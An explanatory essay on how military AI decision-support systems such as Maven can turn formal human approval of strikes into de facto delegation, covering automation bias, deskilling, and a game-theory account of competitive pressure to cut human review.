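# Military reliance on AI for analysis and tactics: how decision support can become delegated decision-making

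## What military decision-support systems do and where people decide

An AI decision-support system is software that gathers data and offers assessments, targets or plans that a person may accept or reject. Armed forces have used simpler versions for decades, for example to help air-defence crews spot objects in the sky or to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Those tools follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) reviews the newer systems, which learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. One program can therefore combine drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted calls, though its users often can't see how it arrived at an output.

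The best-known military decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which all US combatant commands (the headquarters that run American operations) now use, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Ukraine's Delta and Israel's Gospel and Lavender are also decision-support systems.

Officially, a person keeps the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), opens with a post in which Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, says, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The value of that promise depends on how much is still undecided when a file reaches the human.

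### One building, from first sighting to strike

The targeting cycle runs from finding a possible target, through approving and carrying out the strike, to assessing the result. Military doctrines divide it differently. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several doctrines into four phases: set the goals, identify targets and the means to attack them, execute the mission, and assess the effect. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the cycle into six phases and call the fourth "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment". In practice, the phases overlap and earlier ones are repeated.

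Take an invented case: a warehouse on the edge of a town, where an enemy may be hiding rocket launchers.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes the human process. Under it, the warehouse would pass through several offices. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a list of places that nobody may strike, such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders.

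With the software in place, a drone passes over and a computer-vision model detects a long vehicle beside the warehouse. The vehicle appears inside a yellow box on a Maven screen, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes. An analyst reviews the label and makes the first human decision, a small one about whether the vehicle is a launcher.

Next the software combines the picture with other information. In a worked example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, it combines intercepted enemy conversations, satellite images and residents' social-media posts about unusual military movement. Analysts receive a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. Suppose the warehouse is fourth. Its place on the list is already a nomination, which is a proposal by a person or a system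 to treat something as a target.

Someone must also check the warehouse against the no-strike list. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that air planners have mostly kept these lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. If one office adds a building to the list while another works from an old copy, civilians or friendly troops may die. A single shared database prevents this error if its entries are correct.

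The next step is choosing a weapon. An analyst asks for strike options, and the software pairs aircraft or launchers with munitions. In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, the user compares candidates by time to strike, distance and fuel. It is less clear how much of this step software can do. Defense One lists matching munitions to targets as one of Maven's three core functions, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI is unlikely to do weaponeering for air missions reliably and would leave it to experienced people. Both can be right, because sorting nearby aircraft by fuel is much easier than predicting what a bomb will do to a warehouse and the flats behind it.

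In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's example, if the launchers get ready to leave, the analyst asks the software for new options that use only the forces already on station. The software offers a munition with a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. In the review step, the targeting officer, the commander and a military lawyer check this proposal and may refuse it. They weigh the risk that the target escapes against the added risk to civilians.

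In the US Army's version, the strike request goes up the chain of command for approval, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). Once someone approves it, the software sends the order to a firing unit. Drones or satellites then observe the target again after the strike, and analysts use the new data to assess the damage and revise the target list.

A planned air strike takes far longer. US doctrine allows 72 hours from guidance to the start of the flying day. Finding and nominating targets takes about 24 hours, choosing weapons and aircraft takes another 30 (the two stages overlap), and writing the orders takes six. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to produce the aircraft schedule in minutes, which might cut a stage that now takes 12 to 18 hours to a few hours, mostly spent on review. Writing the orders would become nearly automatic. Much of the work removed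 is drudgery, but the slower process also gave more people a reason to open the warehouse's file. A faster process keeps that benefit only if the command sets aside time for it.

### The six functions

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, all of which the warehouse has just met in some form.

| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
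| Ingest | Takes in data of many kinds and keeps one knowledge base current | Sensor reports, weather, unit positions, social-media posts |
| Generate | Draws out what a particular user needs | For a corps artillery officer: likely threats, their priority, and the units best able to engage them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges a screen around one assigned task |
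| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | After a person approves, Maven sends target data and fire orders to artillery units |
| Share | Gives other authorised users the same picture | Software filters a report by classification before an ally receives it |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Maven reads the status of firing units from the Army's artillery control system and sends target assignments back |

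The approval in the "automate" row applies to what happens after the decision. The definition of "generate" does not require approval, even though that step placed the warehouse fourth on a list.

The same functions also apply outside targeting, and can show a logistics planner which artillery battery will soon run short of shells. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn of a "cascading effect" even in logistics, because supply decisions influence how a force can fight later.

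### How this differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons in only one of the four phases of the targeting cycle, mission execution, while decision-support systems can be used in all four, though their use for setting overall goals is still mostly an aspiration.

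Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also cause harm in different ways. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farm truck for a launcher will attack the truck unless something prevents it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, nothing happens until a person believes the output and acts on it. The safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits that people set beforehand on target types, area and duration, along with some means of stopping it. Safe use of a decision-support system depends entirely on whether its users can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

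Rules govern autonomous weapons more closely than decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. They attribute this to a presumption that such systems leave human judgement intact because they only inform the use of force.

Changing a setting can move a system from one category to the other. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently. Because both modes use the same hardware, Blanchard and Bruun doubt that a fixed line between the two categories is much use during a mission.

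Two stock phrases describe the difference between those modes. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot proceed until the person acts, and *on* the loop when the system proceeds by itself while the person watches and can stop it. If the person does nothing, the system launches the missile at the warehouse only in the second case.

The warehouse case has a human in the loop, but that phrase only describes where the person is in the process. Nadibaidze and colleagues, drawing on research into air-defence systems and other weapons, caution that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. The phrase is also too simple for a headquarters where several programs exchange data and several people each see part of it.

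### Boyd's loop, and where the person enters it

Military writing also uses "loop" for a different idea, easily confused with this one. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd described fighting as a repeating cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Combatants gather information, make sense of it, choose a course of action and carry it out. By then the situation has changed, and the loop begins again. Armed forces hope that AI will help them complete it faster than their opponents.

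In the warehouse example, observing is the drone filming. Orienting is interpreting a long grey shape in the video as "launcher, probably in use, few civilians near". Deciding is the commander's approval, and acting is the strike. Software can contribute to all four steps, but it contributes most to the first two, and the shape has already been labelled a launcher by the time the commander gets involved.

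Nadibaidze and colleagues cite the researcher Merel Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel do about 85 to 90 percent of targeting. If that is roughly right, a force could automate most of the work without changing the commander's authority to approve targets.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is doing the wrong thing because the machine recommended it, as when the analyst accepts the label "launcher" although another photograph in the file shows farm machinery. An error of omission is failing to do something because the machine gave no prompt, as when the software raises no alarm about civilians and nobody asks whether a night shift sleeps in the warehouse. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no faulty recommendation on the screen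 to question.

The opposite error is algorithm aversion: rejecting a machine's advice even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgement. An analyst who saw the software mislabel two buses last week may reject a correct nomination today. Aversion keeps the decision in human hands but can make it worse. A command that simply orders its reviewers to be more sceptical may replace one kind of error with the other.

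Stated confidence is a poor guide to whether an output is correct, because AI classifiers can attach high confidence to a wrong answer, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note. For the most part, no tool yet exists to warn an operator when an output is more likely to be false.

### De facto delegation

De facto delegation occurs when a person formally makes a decision but the machine's output determines the result. This can happen without anyone intending it or changing the rules.

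In the warehouse example, the commander might have an hour to review forty nominations, or ninety seconds for each. The file identifies the warehouse as a launcher site with high confidence and lists few civilians. An analyst has validated the label, and a lawyer has not objected. The commander approves the nomination, which satisfies the literal terms of Cooper's promise.

The analyst, however, confirmed only that a shape in one image looked like a launcher. The lawyer worked from the software's estimate of civilian harm. The commander took two colleagues' names as evidence of two independent checks, when both rested on the same record. If the image was three weeks old and the launchers had gone, none of them could have noticed from what they were shown. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list this among the risks, noting that staff may check less because they assume that the system "already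 cross-checks everything".

If the commander would have approved the cold store next door had the software put it in fourth place instead, with the same confidence and the same estimate, then the software made the choice between the two buildings.

A commander who agrees with the software hasn't necessarily delegated the decision to it. With ten minutes to decide, the same commander opens the image, sees its date, asks for another drone pass, learns that the launchers are still there and approves the strike. The software's advice and the outcome are the same as if she had approved it without checking, but a different finding would have stopped the strike.

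Delegation can also happen when software leaves targets or options off the screen. If a list shows ten targets, the software has in effect rejected the eleventh, and no one reviews that choice. If the software only offers ways to strike a warehouse, the commander has to think of watching it for another day without the software's help. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe this when they write that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

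Commanders have always signed papers that others prepared, without checking every photograph themselves, but a staff divides that preparation among people who can each object. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has praised Maven for replacing eight or nine systems with one. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that a commander using Maven can identify a target and select a strike package by clicking on a screen. Moving detections between the older systems by hand was slow and prone to error, but it also meant that another person saw each detection.

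Explaining how approval could become a formality is much easier than establishing how often it has. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson believes that the work behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify it is eroding (summarised in GZERO Media, 2026). This is a journalist's judgement, without a figure for how often approvals go unchecked, but the ninety-second review would produce the erosion she describes.

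## How reliance grows from sorting data to choosing targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. According to CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage. Satellites added more images to review. In 2022 an executive at the imagery company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of the firm's images.

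Nine years later the programme's main product, the Maven Smart System, ranks targets, compares weapons and sends fire orders. The software took over more human work at each stage of its development.

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The early software took the first look at video, drawing boxes around vehicles and people and counting them. People trained it by labelling images by hand, about 150,000 of them by the end of 2017. Analysts still judged whether each box was right, but a person who checks boxes mostly sees the frames in which the software found something.

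Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. He found a partner in the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army formation that deploys at short notice and wanted the software for its artillery. Probasco reports that this change of direction diverted money and technology from the intelligence agencies' plans, and that the two communities clashed over it.

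The corps's first experiment with the Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. In the corps's first Scarlet Dragon exercise that year, the software picked out a tank in satellite images, a person approved the target, and the system signalled a rocket launcher to fire. The process took 743 minutes, but the software had begun to do the work of the staff who pass detections from the intelligence side to the people who shoot.

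Developers then rebuilt the system in 90-day rounds, each tied to an exercise, with engineers sitting beside the soldiers. By 2022 it was central to the corps's targeting and was also gathering the material for each target. Cukor has said that before such tools, his people spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Soldiers did not always rely on the system, though. Probasco describes operators who switched the algorithms off when they noticed that recognition had become less accurate.

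Large language models came next. They are trained on huge amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. In late 2024 the Pentagon began to add Claude, Anthropic's model, through Palantir, the data company that builds the Maven Smart System. A former Maven technology chief told Manson, the Bloomberg reporter, that such models find patterns across thousands of detections. They also help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop courses of action, which are complete options for carrying out a mission. This is a bigger change than counting trucks, because the models now help analysts decide what the trucks mean. Manson wrote in GZERO Media that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000.

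In May 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then ran much of Maven, announced 20,000 active users, more than double the number in January. That figure, from *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (Whitworth, 2025), covers everyone who reached the agency's Maven products through any of more than 35 tools, so it may include people who did not use the Maven Smart System. Later figures differ. CSIS extrapolates to roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that users double every six months, while press reports in March 2026 gave close to 25,000 American personnel. Having an account also doesn't mean relying on the system. In 2024 US Central Command had about 13,000 accounts, and about 2,500 account holders logged in at least a few times a week.

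By early 2026 every combatant command held Maven licences. In a March memo, two months after the Pentagon's new AI strategy, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" (an approved acquisition programme with a place in the budget) by the end of September, and moved it to the Pentagon's central AI office. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion programme. Central Command used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. NGA's director had also announced that from June 2026 Maven would send commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence. Under that plan the software would also write the reports, a task that had required analysts to put the evidence into words.

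*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), by the American technology-policy group SCSP, finds that US defence and intelligence organisations still rely mainly on people to analyse imagery. SCSP calls this a strategic weakness and wants it fixed, which gives it some reason to understate how much has already been automated. If the finding is right, it is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about delegation, because many analysts still do the work by hand and could teach it.

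### The claim that 20 people did the work of 2,000

The most repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people used it to do what once took 2,000. It goes back to Probasco's 2024 study, where she wrote that the corps, with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She wrote that the older cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". By 2025 Whitworth was telling his audience that the 2003 cell "had" more than two thousand people, which changes the meaning, because a cell can draw on the work of people who aren't part of it.

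The "2,000" may be the staff of the whole air operations centre, which U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) puts at 1,966 on 21 March 2003. The figures are close, though Probasco's "more than two thousand" is slightly higher and nobody has confirmed that they describe the same group. If they do, most of those people were doing other work. In 30 days the centre managed 41,404 sorties, including airlift and refuelling, and coordinated rescues and leaflet drops. In the same period it carried out 156 missions against the most urgent targets and another 686 against mobile or otherwise important ones, about 28 a day in total.

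There is still a case for counting the wider staff, because the U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes the urgent-target cell checking with the centre's other planners before any attack was approved. But then the corps's count of 20 people should also include the engineers from at least 21 companies, the contractor that tested the algorithms and the people who labelled the training images. Data labelling alone is now a large business, and in late 2025 NGA signed a contract for it worth up to $708 million over seven years.

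The two groups also did different work under different conditions. The corps was running exercises with practice targets, where a mistake kills nobody. Its system directed mainly artillery and missiles, while the 2003 centre directed aircraft, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning for aircraft "significantly more complex". Satellites and networks also improved in the twenty years between the two, and the comparison can't be used to separate the effect of those improvements from that of AI.

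Probasco withholds operational details because the system is in use, and she gives no rate of wrong targets for either group. The published comparison of their "performance" would therefore look the same if a cell matched the old one in speed but made more or fewer mistakes.

One senior targeting officer estimated in 2024 that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, less than a threefold gain. Most of the saving must therefore come from gathering and passing along information, as one would expect. The 20-for-2,000 claim is decent evidence that a small, well-supported cell can move targets through an exercise quickly, but poor evidence that a headquarters can give up 99 of every 100 posts. A planner who used it to justify such cuts would be removing people whose work nobody had compared with the cell's.

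### How accurate the recognition is

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are old. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeated in 2026, showed that the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between missing a tank and labelling a school bus as a tank, though only the second mistake can put the bus on a target list.

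Computer vision has improved since those tests, so 60 percent is not a reliable figure for Maven's accuracy today. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer one. CSIS writes that performance has "improved dramatically" by all accounts but gives no recognition score. The Maven figures in Whitworth's speech measured speed and use. For instance, he said that the models' delay in producing detections had fallen by 80 percent in a year, and that one unit had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. He also said that his agency had accredited two AI models under new standards, which is a start, but outsiders can learn little from this without a published error rate.

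The conditions of use probably matter more than any average accuracy figure. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that builds partly autonomous drones, told Military Times in an article carried by Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives against targets in the open. His experience is with drones rather than Maven, but it suggests that a commander should ask for the error rate with the command's own sensors, terrain and weather. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. A general said it had been trained on the wrong data.

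### Why the steps are hard to reverse

In principle, a command can always turn the software off. This worked for the operators who disabled failing algorithms because they could still tell that the results were getting worse and knew how to do the work without the algorithms, but both abilities weaken as people use the software.

Staff cuts come first, since reducing the number of people needed is one of the main reasons to buy the system. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect it to reduce manpower in nearly every stage of planning an air campaign. They also warn that leaders who see how fast it moves information may underestimate how many people are needed to make the remaining judgements, and that a force reduced in this way copes less well if the system fails.

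The Pentagon has already cut related posts for other reasons. In early 2026, according to Politico's reporting in Air Force Times, it removed about 90 percent of the staff of its centre for protecting civilians and reduced Central Command's civilian-casualty assessment team from ten people to one. Nothing published ties those cuts to Maven, but they removed people whose job was to consider harm to civilians just as the rate of targeting rose.

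According to the 2003 records, the air operations centre had 672 people before the war and nearly tripled in size for it, so a force can add staff quickly. Only about 43 percent of the staff had received formal training for such a centre, but the newcomers could join colleagues who did the work by hand every day. A headquarters that tried to hire people back after automating the work for ten years might have few such colleagues left.

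Skill is therefore harder to replace. Psychologists call handing mental work to something or someone else, such as a calendar or a staff officer, "cognitive offloading." Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite studies in which people who offload heavily to AI score lower on critical thinking. Those results are correlations, and people who dislike thinking critically may offload more.

Medicine offers a more direct measurement. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected growths on the video during an examination. It compared only examinations done without the software, in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom these experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,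 fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the drop.

How far this finding applies to a headquarters depends on the job. An analyst who searches drone video for launchers works much as those doctors do, scanning moving pictures for a rare object while software draws boxes on the screen. For that analyst the study is a fair warning, especially about missing things once the boxes are gone. It is much less relevant to a commander weighing military gain against the risk to civilians, because that judgment is not a visual search and can't be scored by a detection rate. The study also covers people who had already mastered the skill, so it can't show how a young analyst would do who has only ever checked the software's boxes and may never have learned to search without them. No comparable measurement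 of military analysts seems to be public. A command could make its own by having analysts work through a batch of images unaided every few months and comparing the scores.

Commanders also get used to the new tempo, the rate at which a force decides and acts. Army leaders have set a goal of making 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If all 20 members of a cell did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Once a campaign plan assumes a rate close to that, staff who want to go back to manual work have to tell a general that most of the targets will have to wait.

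Speeding up one stage also puts pressure on the stages around it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that quicker artillery targeting means guns run out of ammunition sooner, and they propose an AI system for resupply to keep up. The proposal is sensible, but a command that later wanted to slow its targeting would then have a supply system and staff built for the faster rate.

Growing reliance is harder to notice when officers believe the software has already cross-checked everything. They do fewer checks of their own, so they find fewer errors, and the short list of known errors seems to confirm their belief. Only someone who looks for mistakes can break this cycle, but staff who are short of time drop that work first.

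A dispute with a supplier inadvertently tested how easily the Pentagon could reverse its reliance on AI. In March 2026, after disagreeing with Anthropic about limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove the model from their military products. A senior official admitted that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to others. Palantir has since named models from other companies, including OpenAI and xAI, as Claude's replacements in Maven. The Pentagon could replace the model, with some difficulty, but it continued to use software for the same work.

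### When the software frees people to think

Supporters of these systems reasonably reply that much of the old work was drudgery, and that people who spend their day copying coordinates between screens aren't exercising judgement either. Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that "in a perfect world" AI would take over technical detail and leave people more time for larger choices, such as whether a strike complies with the laws of war.

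Kahn also gives an example in which giving up control is clearly right. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 fighter from an aircraft carrier, the Navy tells the pilot to keep both hands off the stick, because the flight computer sets the correct angle more reliably than a person can. Little is lost if pilots forget how to do this manually. But every launch poses nearly the same physical problem, the Navy can test the computer thousands of times, and a failure is obvious within seconds. In targeting, by contrast, a wrong target may look right on the screen, and the error may not be discovered for weeks, if ever.

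Whether that reply holds for targeting depends on what happens to the hours saved. As a rough upper limit based on Cukor's figures, if people once spent 3 percent of their time on analysis and software now did all the gathering, the same staff could spend about 33 times as long on analysis. But an anonymous NGA official quoted in Manson's book credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain, or fifty times in all. A force that used all of that capacity with the same staff would give each target a third less analysis than before, and less still if it also cut staff. These are loose numbers from people who believed in the project, so the calculation only illustrates how easily processing more targets can use up the time that automation saves.

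There is some evidence that volume rises. Whitworth said that analysts had gone through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. Reviewing more footage can help, since analysts may otherwise miss a family or a rocket launcher. But the increase means that at least some of the benefit went into looking at more pictures, and no published figure shows how much went into examining each one more carefully.

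The reply holds where a command keeps its reviewers and doesn't let the number of targets each one handles rise as fast as the software allows. The reviewers also need enough training and independent information to disagree with what they see. The software doesn't provide any of these conditions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, say that speeding up a process rarely improves operations much unless a force also changes who decides, who validates and who oversees. Suppose the software saves the analyst on the warehouse case three hours. Her judgement counts for more than it did before if she uses that time to find out who works in the building at night, but for less if her command gives her thirty more buildings to review instead.

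## Why competition pushes armed forces to delegate

A command that gives its analyst thirty more buildings, instead of more time for one, may be thinking of an enemy who won't wait. Officials in several countries now argue that rivalry leaves them little choice. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

- The force that decides and acts faster wins.
- Human review costs time.
- Rivals will cut their review.
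- Therefore we must cut ours.

In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the Terminators make decisions faster than people assisted by machines, "even if they're bad" decisions. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, quotes Work and calls this a security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in a way that makes others less safe, and they respond in kind. Scharre denies that it was an arms race in the usual sense, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast. In 2020 AI research took about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. But he sees a possible "arms race in speed", in which everyone automates more and nobody ends up ahead.

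Competition favors delegation only if falling behind does more harm than the mistakes that human review would have caught.

### Why review becomes the thing to cut

In a hypothetical 600-minute targeting cycle, review takes 30 minutes. An officer who wants to speed up the cycle will try to shorten other steps first, because halving the review time would save only 15 minutes.

Now suppose software does the other 570 minutes of work 100 times faster, in 5.7 minutes. The cycle then takes 35.7 minutes, and review is 84 percent of it. The reviewers work as fast as before, but review is now the main limit on the cycle's speed. Halving the review time would save 15 minutes, while making the software another ten times faster would save only about five.

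If software speeds up everything except the half-hour review by a factor of *s*, the cycle lasts 570/*s* + 30 minutes, so it can never become more than 20 times faster. Computer engineers call this relationship Amdahl's law.

The percentage overstates the problem. Review still takes 30 minutes, and the force has already saved more than nine hours. That last half-hour may be decisive if rocket launchers are about to leave a warehouse, but it will hardly ever matter if the target is a bridge. The command could double the review to an hour and still finish in 65.7 minutes, nine times faster than before.

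When there are many targets, reviewers can also work in parallel. An essay on AI and oversight in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, calculates that the thousand strikes reported in 24 hours of the war with Iran left about 86 seconds per targeting decision. Nobody timed the reviewers. The figure is the length of a day divided by the number of strikes, which assumes that reviewers handled one target at a time and had looked at none of them beforehand. Twenty-one teams working round the clock could spend half an hour on each of a thousand targets. But a command that bought the software to shrink its staff won't have twenty-one teams, and 86 seconds becomes more realistic there.

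### A game between two states

A simple game shows when rivalry forces a state to delegate and when it doesn't. Two states each choose whether to keep human review or delegate targeting decisions to software. If only one delegates, it is faster and gains 3 points, while the slower state loses 3. If both make the same choice, neither is faster. A state that delegates also loses 2 points to errors, whatever its rival does.

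If both sides keep human review, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains 3 from speed and loses 2 from errors, for a net of 1, while the other gets −3. If both delegate, neither has an advantage in speed but the errors remain, so each gets −2.

If its rival keeps review, a state gets 1 instead of 0 by delegating, and if its rival delegates, it gets −2 instead of −3. Delegating is better either way, so both states delegate and get −2, although both would have got 0 if they had kept review. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a state that is certain its rival will keep review does better by delegating.

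If the error cost rises to 4, the result reverses. Against a rival that keeps review, a state gets −1 by delegating and 0 by keeping review. Against a rival that delegates, it gets −4 by delegating and −3 by keeping review. Each state does better by keeping review whatever its rival does, so both keep it without any agreement.

In the last case, the gain from getting ahead is only 1, the loss from falling behind is 3, and the harm from errors is 2. Each state does best by copying the other, so each keeps review if it trusts the other to do the same.

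| Gain, loss and error cost | Both keep review | Delegate while the rival keeps review | Keep review while the rival delegates | Both delegate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 | Both delegate |
| 3, 3, 4 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −4 | Both keep review |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −2 | Each copies what it expects of the other |

In the last case, a state's best choice depends on how likely its rival is to keep review. If *p* is that probability, keeping review is worth −3(1 − *p*) on average and delegating is worth *p* − 2. These are equal when *p* is one half, so a state should keep review if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. An agreement that both sides could check might raise each side's estimate of *p* above one half.

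The error cost in these sums includes only the harm that the state counts. An army bears the harm itself when it shells its own infantry or wastes a scarce missile on a farm truck. When it kills civilians in another country, they and their families bear the harm, which enters the sums only if the state cares about it or if voters, courts or allies make it care. Suppose the full error cost is 4 and foreign civilians bear half of it. A state that counts all of it keeps review, but if the same state counts only its own half, it is back in the prisoner's dilemma and delegates, even though the software and the rival are the same.

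This also weakens the argument that a state must cut its review because its rivals will cut theirs. Even against a ruthless rival that will delegate whatever happens, the right choice depends on how much the state would lose by falling behind. If it puts that loss at 3 and the loss from errors at 4, it gets −3 by keeping review and −4 by delegating too, so it should accept being slower. If falling behind would mean a loss of 6, it should delegate.

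The model leaves a lot out. Real states can choose to review only some targets, they face each other many times, and they can't easily see whether the other side's officers read the files. The model also assumes that software adds errors, which isn't always true. If software made fewer mistakes than the tired people it replaced, the model would imply that a state should delegate even without a rival.

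### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself. He describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He also asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment here presumably means how well a system does what people intend.) In the terms of the game, he believes the loss is larger than the error cost, though he estimates neither.

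Most of the memo is about getting software to the troops quickly, not about striking quickly. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification as "blockers", along with contracting and data sharing, and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

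The strategy does cover targeting, however. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". AI agents are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves, and the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Every lead project must report monthly on how fast it deploys software and on its "operational cycle-time". The public text doesn't require projects to report wrong targets or how often reviewers reject a nominated target. If a project's cycle lasts 36 minutes and review takes 30 of them, its manager can improve the monthly figure most by shortening the review. Hegseth hasn't ordered managers to do that, but the measures he chose give them an incentive to.

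Cutting tests also makes it harder for a force to learn how much harm its errors do, and without that knowledge a state can't tell whether it is in the game where it should delegate or the one where it shouldn't. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under schedule pressure, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow called vortex ring state. In April 2000, that airflow caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the pressure to rush can arise without an enemy.

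The argument has since entered doctrine. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting manual in April 2026 without publishing it. The manual anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. It says the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The sentence about autonomous systems is a forecast, not an order, but officers who plan around it will build forces that can work without human review.

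AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 memo, President Trump told the armed forces to adopt AI faster but also ordered an updated directive on autonomous weapons.

### What China's writing and purchases can show

American officials who say that rivals will cut human review usually have China in mind. Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", when combat moves faster than people can decide. Scharre's sources for this include a 2016 article by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. But American writers were describing the same prospect at about the same time, calling it "hyperwar". Predicting such a war isn't the same as planning to remove human reviewers, and planners in either country could mistake the other's predictions for plans.

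China is also building decision-support systems and, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, experimenting with them for both tactics and strategy. Experiments and purchases are better evidence than essays because they cost money, but they mainly show that the Chinese military wants faster staff work. The United States bought Maven for the same reason and still says that people make the decisions. Orders and staffing determine how long an officer gets to review a target file and what happens to one who rejects a nominated target, so even a full list of Chinese contracts wouldn't show either.

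China has committed itself to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites the November 2024 agreement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this. The agreement doesn't cover ordinary targeting, and a promise is hard to verify. Still, the claim that China will cut human review of conventional strikes is a guess, though perhaps a good one. A state in the game that depends on trust needs to know whether the probability of such a cut is closer to 30 or 70 percent.

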